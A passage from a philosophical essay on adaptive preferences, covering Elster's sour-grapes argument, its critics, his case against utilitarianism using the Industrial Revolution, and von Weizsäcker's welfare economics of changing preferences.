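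Breakey supports the idea with the case of Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. Now an adult and free of them, she still loves the game for the exercise, the competition and her own skill. Her parents treated her badly, but stopping her from playing would harm her. Her preference came from coercion rather than a shrinking set of options, but if a preference with such a bad origin can deserve respect, it is hard to see why one should lose all claim to respect because it began as a way of coping with disappointment.

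Breakey also thinks that Elster's contrast between unconscious adaptation and Stoic training leaves out most of what people do. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells himself to make the best of things, is consciously changing what he wants, but he is far from following a Stoic regimen. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic Adaptation", after the ancient schools that linked happiness to having desires one can fulfil, and says it can be deliberate or largely unconscious. He distinguishes it from sour grapes, in which a person also decides that what he lost was not worth wanting. Since nearly everyone wants to be happy, Breakey presumes that most people would endorse a preference they had acquired by giving up a hopeless desire.

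Breakey makes an exception for people who are mistaken about their prospects. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus described young women who devoted themselves to looking attractive because men seemed to value them for nothing else. Breakey reads them as adapting to what they saw as their only chance of happiness, without knowing about other ways to be happy or how short-lived this one would be. They would probably not endorse the preference if they knew more. A person who knows only her present life can easily endorse her preferences, so her endorsement doesn't mean much, but nobody can know every alternative.

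### Preferences that do not fit together

We might be able to find the fault in sour grapes without asking about hidden causes or imagining what a person would say on reflection. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences.

The employee who missed a promotion decided that the top job was not worth having. He may still care more about money and responsibility than about leisure, and know that the top job offers more of both. If so, his new preference conflicts with the standards by which he judges jobs. If he had planned the change, he would have worked on those standards too, perhaps by learning to enjoy his free time, and then his preference for the lesser job would make sense. On this view, his current preferences are flawed regardless of how he came to have them.

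But adaptation can be thorough. Over several years, and without noticing, the employee may come to care less about money and more about his garden. His preferences will then be as coherent as a planner's. Elster would still say they lack autonomy, but he would need a reason other than incoherence.

Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, looks for the error in how a person's reasons change. In one example, a driver with a long commute cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If the efficient car is unavailable, she can sensibly buy the elegant one. But if she also decides that fuel efficiency matters less than she thought, she is making a mistake, because the commute that made her care about it is as long as ever. Eftekhari says the same about someone who changes her opinion of an option's qualities because she cannot have it. Its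 being out of reach is no reason to think it was worse all along, though it can be a good reason to stop pursuing it. Some people may still carry on because giving up would betray their deepest values.

This criticism can apply to the employee with the garden if his old standards rested on reasons that still hold. If he wanted money to support his sick mother, and she is still ill, he has no good reason to care less about it. But many preferences do not rest on further reasons. A fox who simply likes the taste of grapes, and then stops liking it, has made no error of reasoning, even if the height of the vine caused the change.

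### Whether adaptation is to blame

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences are a red herring. In his view, something may well be wrong with many of them, but their being adaptive does not explain what it is.

*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) describes two cases. In one, a teenager wants above all to be a great composer. She discovers that she lacks the talent but could be a very good philosopher, and comes to prefer philosophy to music. In the other, a woman in a very patriarchal society eats too little to stay healthy so that her husband and children can have more than they need. She defends this sacrifice, but has come to prefer it because her society punishes women who refuse. Both preferences are adaptive, but only the second is troubling. The obvious complaints about it are that it ruins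 her health and that other people have treated her unjustly. Going hungry would be just as bad for her if she had always wanted to eat so little.

Dorsey's challenge is hardest to answer when the only apparent objection to a preference is that it adapted. Suppose the two clerks who look down on the top job are equally healthy, well informed and content, but the first has always looked down on it and the second has done so only since he was passed over. Anyone who thinks only the second clerk's preference is faulty has to explain what is wrong with it without just repeating that it adapted.

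Eftekhari's account is partly an attempt to meet this challenge. If the second clerk changed his opinion of the job because he could not get it, the adaptation is the mistake. Dorsey could reply that it is only one example of bad reasoning, and that bad reasoning is to blame. That may be true, but then what is wrong with the preference would no longer be separate from the adaptation. Dorsey's challenge remains unanswered, however, for the fox who simply loses his taste for grapes.

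Other critics question Elster's standards. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) argues that people can adjust their desires to what is possible and still be autonomous and rational, and blames Elster's conclusion on a defective idea of human experience common in rational choice theory. Costella, in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, doubts that a preference has to be autonomous to be rational. She thinks philosophers have confused whether an adaptive preference is rational with whether it contributes to a person's well-being.

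### Finding out and not minding

The disagreement is clearest when a person adapts without knowing it, later finds out and still approves of the new preference. Suppose a young man wants to be a concert pianist, fails to get into a conservatory and becomes a piano teacher. Over the years he loses his wish to perform and never asks himself why. At 50 he finds his old letters and realises that the rejection changed him. He thinks about it for a long time and concludes that he would still rather teach, because he likes his pupils and hates travelling.

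Bruckner would call the preference rational. He would say the same of the teacher's preference at 40, before the teacher found the letters, as long as the teacher would have endorsed it then too. Colburn would reach much the same verdict if he accepted the repudiation condition. Bovens would ask whether the preference fits the teacher's other preferences, and it apparently does. Dorsey would regard the letters as irrelevant from the start. Eftekhari would ask whether the teacher's reasons are new or whether he began to think badly of touring only because nobody would ever ask him to tour.

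Elster is the hardest to satisfy, because he judges a preference by how it arose, and the person's later approval does not change that. But Elster's own evidence for freedom suggests how the teacher could defend his preference. If an orchestra now offered him a season of concerts and he turned it down, necessity could not be sustaining his preference. If he is too old to perform, he cannot show this, and we have only his word that he does not mind.

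How far we can trust the pianist's word depends on whether adaptation has also changed the standards he uses when he reflects. Pettigrew describes a gay man from a religious community that abhors his sexuality, who comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are unavailable. He may also come to prefer having that preference, and so on at every higher level. His endorsement would be sincere, but it would have the same source as the preference. The philosopher David Enoch therefore argued in 2020 that preferences are not autonomous if injustice to the person shaped them in the appropriate way, "even if endorsed". If the conservatory had rejected the pianist because of his religion, Enoch would have reason to distrust the pianist's contentment, however carefully the pianist had thought about it.

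Pettigrew thinks this goes too far. He imagines another gay man, who lives in a severely homophobic society and prides himself on never needing help. The man cannot overcome police intimidation and street attacks by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. In time he comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed on his own. Oppression caused this preference by removing the option he originally wanted, yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices lack autonomy.

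Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's criterion is circular. Suppose a society offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and both come to moderately prefer the roles they are offered. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's view that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch could avoid the circularity by deciding what people are entitled to without consulting their preferences, but he would then need a separate theory of justice.

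Bruckner's view is therefore convincing for the teacher who turns down the concerts, but much less so for the man whose every standard has adapted along with his desires. Even a sound endorsement has limits. Breakey argues that giving up a desire can be reasonable for one person in her circumstances but not for anybody else. He would let her adaptive preferences decide what she consents to, but not how a society distributes opportunities. The teacher's contentment is therefore a good reason not to push him to perform, but it doesn't justify keeping other people out of the conservatory.

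## The argument against utilitarianism

Giving people new opportunities can change what they want and leave them less satisfied. In the 1982 paper, Elster uses Britain's Industrial Revolution as his main example. Historians disagree about whether it made people better or worse off between 1750 and 1850, and they judge this by real wages, illness, death rates and employment. Elster thinks these are the right things to study, but that anyone interested in welfare should also ask what people wanted.

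If people's wants rose faster than their means of satisfying them, a pessimist could conclude that the standard of living fell, while an opponent could reply that it rose because people could satisfy more wants than before. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, would have welcomed industrialisation even if it made workers poorer, since he thought it roused them from an apathetic existence and gave them dignity. Elster largely agrees with Engels, and thinks no utilitarian can explain why Engels was right.

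### Three states of society

Elster compares a pre-industrial society (x), the industrial society (y) that replaced it, and a possible society (z) in which industry benefits more people or benefits everyone more. He assumes that people's wants change when society moves from x to y. He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented to fit his assumptions.

| State | Total satisfaction with pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction with industrial wants |
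|---|---|---|
| x, pre-industrial | 10 | 2 |
| y, industrial | 8 | 6 |
| z, more fully industrial | 7 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people have x, which suits them best. Afterwards they have y and would hate to go back, but y has improved their lives enough to make them want z. Their satisfaction has fallen from 10 units to 6. Elster imagines them saying, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", and adding that they would now be miserable without them.

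An ordinal utilitarian, who works only with rankings, can compare options within each column but not across the two. Since x ranks above y in the first column and below it in the second, Elster concludes that the ordinal utilitarian has no grounds for recommending either x or y.

A cardinal utilitarian can compare the 10 units people had in x with the 6 they have in y, and must recommend x. Elster finds this unacceptable. People in y are frustrated because they have been released from adaptation, as Elster thinks soldiers were where promotion was common. He thinks the wants of people in y have become more autonomous, and he denies that the smallest loss of welfare must outweigh even the largest gain in autonomy. His objection therefore doesn't depend on the size of the loss in the table, since a cardinal utilitarian would still have to prefer x if people in y got 9.9 units.

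Elster compares adaptation to a drug. He says that we do not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that we should not want people to tranquillise themselves by giving up their wants. He grants that Engels may have exaggerated the mindless bliss of pre-industrial life and overlooked its misery, but he agrees with Engels that such a life was "not worthy of human beings".

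Elster believes that people need some unsatisfied wants to be happy, but a utilitarian could accept that and plan for the best amount. He also argues that frustration beyond that amount may be worth having if autonomy requires it, though he does not claim that frustration is good in itself. He does not recommend pursuing goods endlessly, because at some point the pursuit becomes an addiction, but he thinks Britain was nowhere near that point in the early stages of industrialisation.

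This last judgment is important to the argument, and Elster does little to support it. By his own account, a want that is not adaptive can still come from some other bad process, such as envy of a neighbour. People in y want z, which suggests that they no longer want only what they can get, but does not establish that their new wants are autonomous.

### What a theory of justice has to do

Elster requires two things of any theory of justice or social choice. It must guide action, which means enabling people to make effective choices in most important situations. It must also not strongly violate our moral intuitions about particular cases.

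A theory can appear to meet the first requirement without doing so. Under one version of the Pareto principle, one option is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and society is "indifferent" whenever people disagree. In the town where Ann wants a park and Ben wants a car park, this principle produces a tie. The tie arises only because the principle can't settle disagreements, so the town can't infer from it whether the two plans are equally good.

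Elster is less comfortable with the second requirement. If moral intuitions vary between cultures, it is unclear why they should limit a theory meant for everyone. If they do not vary, they may have a biological origin, which he thinks would make them even less relevant. He hopes that people who start from different intuitions might eventually converge through reflection, and he doesn't see how a theory of justice could do without intuitions.

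Ordinal utilitarianism fails the first requirement because it gives no answer in the choice between x and y. Cardinal utilitarianism gives an answer, but a bad one, so it fails the second requirement. Elster traces both failures to a lack of information. Ordinal rankings omit how satisfied people are. Cardinal totals include this but omit where the satisfaction comes from. For example, a device that measured pleasure might give the same reading for a resigned peasant as for someone who had got what she autonomously wanted.

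Utilitarians can reject the intuition. They may say that if people were happier in x, then x was better, and Engels was wrong to look down on it. Elster has no further argument against someone who gives autonomy no weight of its own. But most people hesitate to call a drugged population well off, and a utilitarian who shares that hesitation has to explain why resignation is different.

The problem also affects non-utilitarian theories. The American philosopher John Rawls judged social arrangements by how they distribute "primary goods", such as income and liberties, rather than by how satisfied people are. Elster points out in a footnote that Rawls still needs preferences to compare bundles when one has more of one good and another has more of a different good, and those preferences may be shaped by sour grapes.

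### Changes of mind that cause no conflict

Autonomy and welfare conflict in the Industrial Revolution example, where people gain one and lose the other, but people who lose a counteradaptive want gain both. The novelty-seeker who traded away nearly all her bread and wine would be better off without her craving for change, and her remaining wants would be more her own.

Learning doesn't create a conflict between Elster and utilitarianism either. If someone tries something she expected to dislike and finds she likes it, Elster thinks social choice should follow her new preference. A utilitarian can agree, and can give more weight to the preferences of people who know both alternatives. Precommitment also creates no conflict, because the person restricts her options to suit preferences she already has. Elster condemns deliberate manipulation because it violates autonomy, regardless of its effect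 on welfare.

Character planning can make people more satisfied without reducing their autonomy. Elster disagrees with Buddhists who see frustration only as a source of misery, and sides with the German philosopher Leibniz, who thought some restlessness essential to happiness. A sensible planner would therefore keep her wants slightly ahead of her means. She would be better off than someone with hopeless ambitions or someone whose wants had shrunk to the level of her means or below it.

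If the villagers in x had been successful Stoics who had chosen their modest wants, the totals in the table would be the same, and only the history of those wants would differ. Elster would then have no reason to object to the villagers' 10 units or to a utilitarian who wanted to preserve them.

### Frustration from false hopes

People in y may be frustrated because they expect too much, as Merton thought the soldiers did, and a utilitarian could discount that frustration. If people in y would get 11 units with accurate expectations, a cardinal utilitarian could recommend y, and the conflict with autonomy would disappear.

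Elster finds it hard to say how much of people's disappointment at not rising in society comes from expecting to rise and how much from wanting to, because he thinks hopes and wants strengthen each other. Drawing on Tocqueville, Merton and Veyne, he suggests that when few people rise, the rest believe they have no chance, but once mobility passes a certain threshold, they believe they are almost certain to rise.

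Elster offers two replies. He doubts that whether we accept a moral theory should depend on facts of this kind, and he suspects that even a realistic view of a modest chance can make people acutely dissatisfied. But he has "less than perfect confidence" in both replies and admits that his argument has a gap.

His first reply is better than he suggests. To show that the sum of satisfaction is not all that matters, he needs only a possible case in which people see their prospects accurately, want more and are less satisfied, whether or not Britain in 1850 was such a case. The gap is more serious for anyone who uses the argument to judge the actual Industrial Revolution, because they would need to know what its workers expected.

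### Comparing societies across a century

Elster assumes that people can rank all three societies both before and after industrialisation. Mongin objects that this credits a villager in 1750 with "a premonition of the society to come". A shopper can rank goods she cannot afford because she knows what they are, but the villager has never seen a factory town. Mongin allows that people in y may be able to judge z even though it does not exist, but he finds no general rule in Elster for when such judgments are possible. A plain utilitarian needs to know only how satisfied people were in x with their old wants and how satisfied they are in y with their new ones.

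Elster can accept this and keep his argument against plain utilitarianism, because a plain utilitarian needs only the figures 10 and 6 to reach the recommendation Elster rejects. His argument against ordinal utilitarianism is harder to save. If the villagers had no opinion about y, the only ranking of x and y comes from people who live in y, and it favours y, so an ordinal utilitarian who relied on that ranking would have an answer after all.

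The political philosopher Brian Barry raised a related objection in his 1983 review of Elster's book for the London Review of Books. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences to compare. Barry imagines asking a man in 1850 whether he would rather have the life of Joe Higgins, who lived a century earlier. The man might say that he would find that life hard, but it would probably have been all right if he had grown up as Higgins. Barry thinks it more sensible to ask whether Higgins was happier, but preference rankings alone cannot answer that.

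Elster could avoid both objections by choosing an example in which change is faster. If a remote valley gets a road, electricity and television within 20 years, many people there will have known both ways of life. They may remember being content without these things and still refuse to give them up.

Mongin also notices that the move from x to y breaks Elster's own condition against reversing strict preferences. The totals in the table reverse for every pair of states. But the condition applies to individuals, and a society can reverse its ranking even if none of its members does. Suppose two of three villagers prefer x to y and the third prefers y, so x wins a majority vote. If the first two become indifferent, y wins by one vote to none, although nobody has reversed a strict preference.

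This does not fix the example, because the two villagers who changed their minds have only become indifferent, whereas Elster describes people who come to want more. Someone who used to prefer x to y and would now hate to return to x has reversed a strict preference.

A better answer is that a reversal shows at most that one of the two rankings is not autonomous, without showing which. A fox who recovers his taste for grapes reverses his preference for going without them, and Elster would say the old preference was not autonomous. He can say the same about the villagers' preference for x. But then the condition cannot establish that their new wants are sound. In the 1982 paper, Elster therefore identifies the release instead by the fact that people now want something outside their feasible set.

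### In defence of satisfying wants

Barry also questions how Elster measures satisfaction. He thinks Elster treats it as the absence of unsatisfied wants, when we could instead count satisfied wants. Suppose a weaver in 1750 has five wants and satisfies them all, while his grandson has 12 and satisfies eight. The grandson has four more frustrated wants than his grandfather, but also three more satisfied ones. On Barry's count, the grandson is better off, and a utilitarian can welcome industrialisation.

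This makes the conflict rarer but doesn't remove it. If the grandson had 12 wants and satisfied only four, he would be worse off by either measure, and Elster could still say that he had gained in autonomy. If we count satisfied wants, people also seem to do better by acquiring many wants that are easy to satisfy. Rawls raised a similar problem when he argued that, if satisfying wants is valuable, it seems we ought to cultivate easily satisfied wants in ourselves and our children.

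In *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction*, Barry (2008) defends the claim that satisfying wants is in general good against both Elster and Rawls. Elster could accept this modest claim, since he holds only that autonomy sometimes matters more than satisfaction. The claim is a problem for him only if satisfying an adaptive want is as good as satisfying any other, and Barry had asked why it should not be in his earlier London Review of Books piece. Barry sees nothing irrational in tastes that follow what is available. People liked knick-knacks more and poaching less in 1850 than in 1750, and he thinks we might simply call such changes fortunate.

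Barry's examples are convincing because little is at stake in them. Someone who loses interest in poaching can still object to the way he lives. But a labourer who no longer wants better wages, or any say over his work, has lost the wants that would have led him to object, and his contentment then counts in favour of the arrangement that produced it. Elster's argument is strongest for wants like the labourer's, although he states it for adaptive preferences in general.

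Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, locates the conflict within a person's own welfare and argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad for her from another. For example, a girl whose village has no secondary school for girls might marry young and come to care above all about her household. At 40, she might be worse off if she gave up that life for a place at a college. But at 15, she might have been better off going to school, where she would have come to want other things. Terlazzo argues that both judgments can hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

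A utilitarian could therefore object to some adaptation without mentioning autonomy. She could open a school for today's girls and leave the woman of 40 as she is. But this objection does not apply to Elster's example, because the alternative there leaves people less satisfied, even judged by the wants they acquire in it.

### Progress in small steps

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has worked for decades on the problem that defeats the ordinal utilitarian. In a British Academy lecture, *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012), he compared changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he cites Elster's paper and considers a person who prefers whichever of two situations he is used to. Von Weizsäcker doubts that we can compare the two situations directly. But the person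 may be able to get from one to the other through small changes, each of which he welcomes at the time.

In an invented example, a worker has 8 units of free time and 2 of goods. He cares about each in proportion to how much of it he is used to, so free time gets a weight of 0.8 and goods a weight of 0.2. He values a bundle at (free time)^0.8 × (goods)^0.2. The weights change once he gets used to a new bundle.

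| Used to (free time, goods) | Offered | Value of what he has | Value of the offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 5, 8 | 6.06 | 5.49 | Refuses |
| 8, 2 | 7, 4 | 6.06 | 6.26 | Accepts |
| 7, 4 | 6, 6 | 5.71 | 6.00 | Accepts |
| 6, 6 | 5, 8 | 6.00 | 6.32 | Accepts |
| 5, 8 | 8, 2 | 6.68 | 3.41 | Refuses |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because his preferences differ from row to row. He refuses to go straight from the first bundle to the last, but he accepts each of three steps that lead there. With these preferences, he accepts a change only if it increases the sum of free time and goods, which rises from 10 to 13 over the three steps. No series of changes he accepts can therefore take him back, and von Weizsäcker would call the last bundle superior in this sense.

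Von Weizsäcker's general result is that, under certain assumptions, a fixed scale of this kind exists whenever welcome steps never lead in a circle. To treat the scale as a measure of progress, he adds the Improvement Axiom, which holds that people would choose a series of improvements over staying where they are, even knowing that their preferences will change, as long as they do not expect to end up back where they started. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he also states the converse of his theorem about conservative people: if welcome steps never form a circle, preferences must be adaptive in his broad sense. He restated the whole theory in a 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*.

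Von Weizsäcker draws a political conclusion nearly opposite to Elster's suspicion. In the 2013 draft, he argues that majorities resist change because they are attached to what they have. The British, Germans and Swiss, for instance, each prefer their own way of paying for health care, and none would vote for another country's. In a market, by contrast, an entrepreneur can launch a product that most people would have rejected beforehand but buy in large quantities once they know it. Von Weizsäcker sees adaptation as part of what makes economic progress possible.

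An ordinal utilitarian could use his method to assess the Industrial Revolution. With only Elster's three states, the villagers in x reject a move to either y or z. But if there were enough stages between x and y, and people welcomed each of them, y would count as progress. Some families may have experienced industrialisation this way, but a hand-loom weaver whose trade collapsed did not.

Even a complete path of steps that people welcome would not answer Elster's other objection. People could still end up less satisfied than they began, so a cardinal utilitarian would still recommend x. Von Weizsäcker also accepts people's preferences at each step regardless of how they arose, so his method does not distinguish a person released from adaptation from one who has adapted again.

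### Why Elster thinks ethics needs history

Amartya Sen objects to measuring welfare by wants for a different reason. He argues that something can be valuable to people who do not dare to want it. A hungry labourer who has learned to expect little is still badly nourished, and Sen would judge his situation by what he is able to do and be. With this approach, there is no need to find out how the labourer's wants arose, but one must decide which abilities matter. Elster still focuses on wants and asks which of them should count.

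The 1982 paper considers two other ways of correcting wants. One, which Elster also credits to Sen, is to consult people's higher-order preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Elster thinks this is useful for some purposes but not a general solution. He notes elsewhere that such preferences can also lack autonomy, as when somebody is addicted to willpower. Von Weizsäcker adds that economists who use this approach treat the higher-order preferences as fixed, although they were trying to avoid assuming fixed preferences.

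The other correction comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that politics should transform preferences through rational public discussion. Ideally, the discussion continues until everyone agrees, so there are no conflicting preferences to add up. Elster objects that decisions often have to be made sooner. He also distrusts the agreement, citing the psychologist Solomon Asch's work on conformity to argue that a dissenting minority may come to agree with the majority merely to relieve dissonance, without anyone forcing or manipulating it. Unanimity is then suspicious for the same reason as wanting only what one can get, so we have to ask how people came to agree.

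Elster concludes that "ethics needs history", because adaptation matters morally and cannot always be detected from people's present preferences. He compares this with other views that look to the past. The philosopher Robert Nozick judged whether people are entitled to their property by how they and earlier owners acquired it. Aristotle thought that a person who cannot act otherwise now may still be to blame if he once could have.

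Elster considers the shortcut of basing decisions on people's past preferences as well as their present ones. If a woman's wants shift whenever her options do, she probably tends to adapt. He calls this a crude guide, since the same person may adapt at one time and not at another. But direct evidence of how a want formed is usually unavailable, so his own approach is hard to use in making decisions. A minister deciding whether to build a railway to a valley whose inhabitants are content cannot trace how each of them became so, but she can find out whether they know they could leave and whether they want anything they cannot have.
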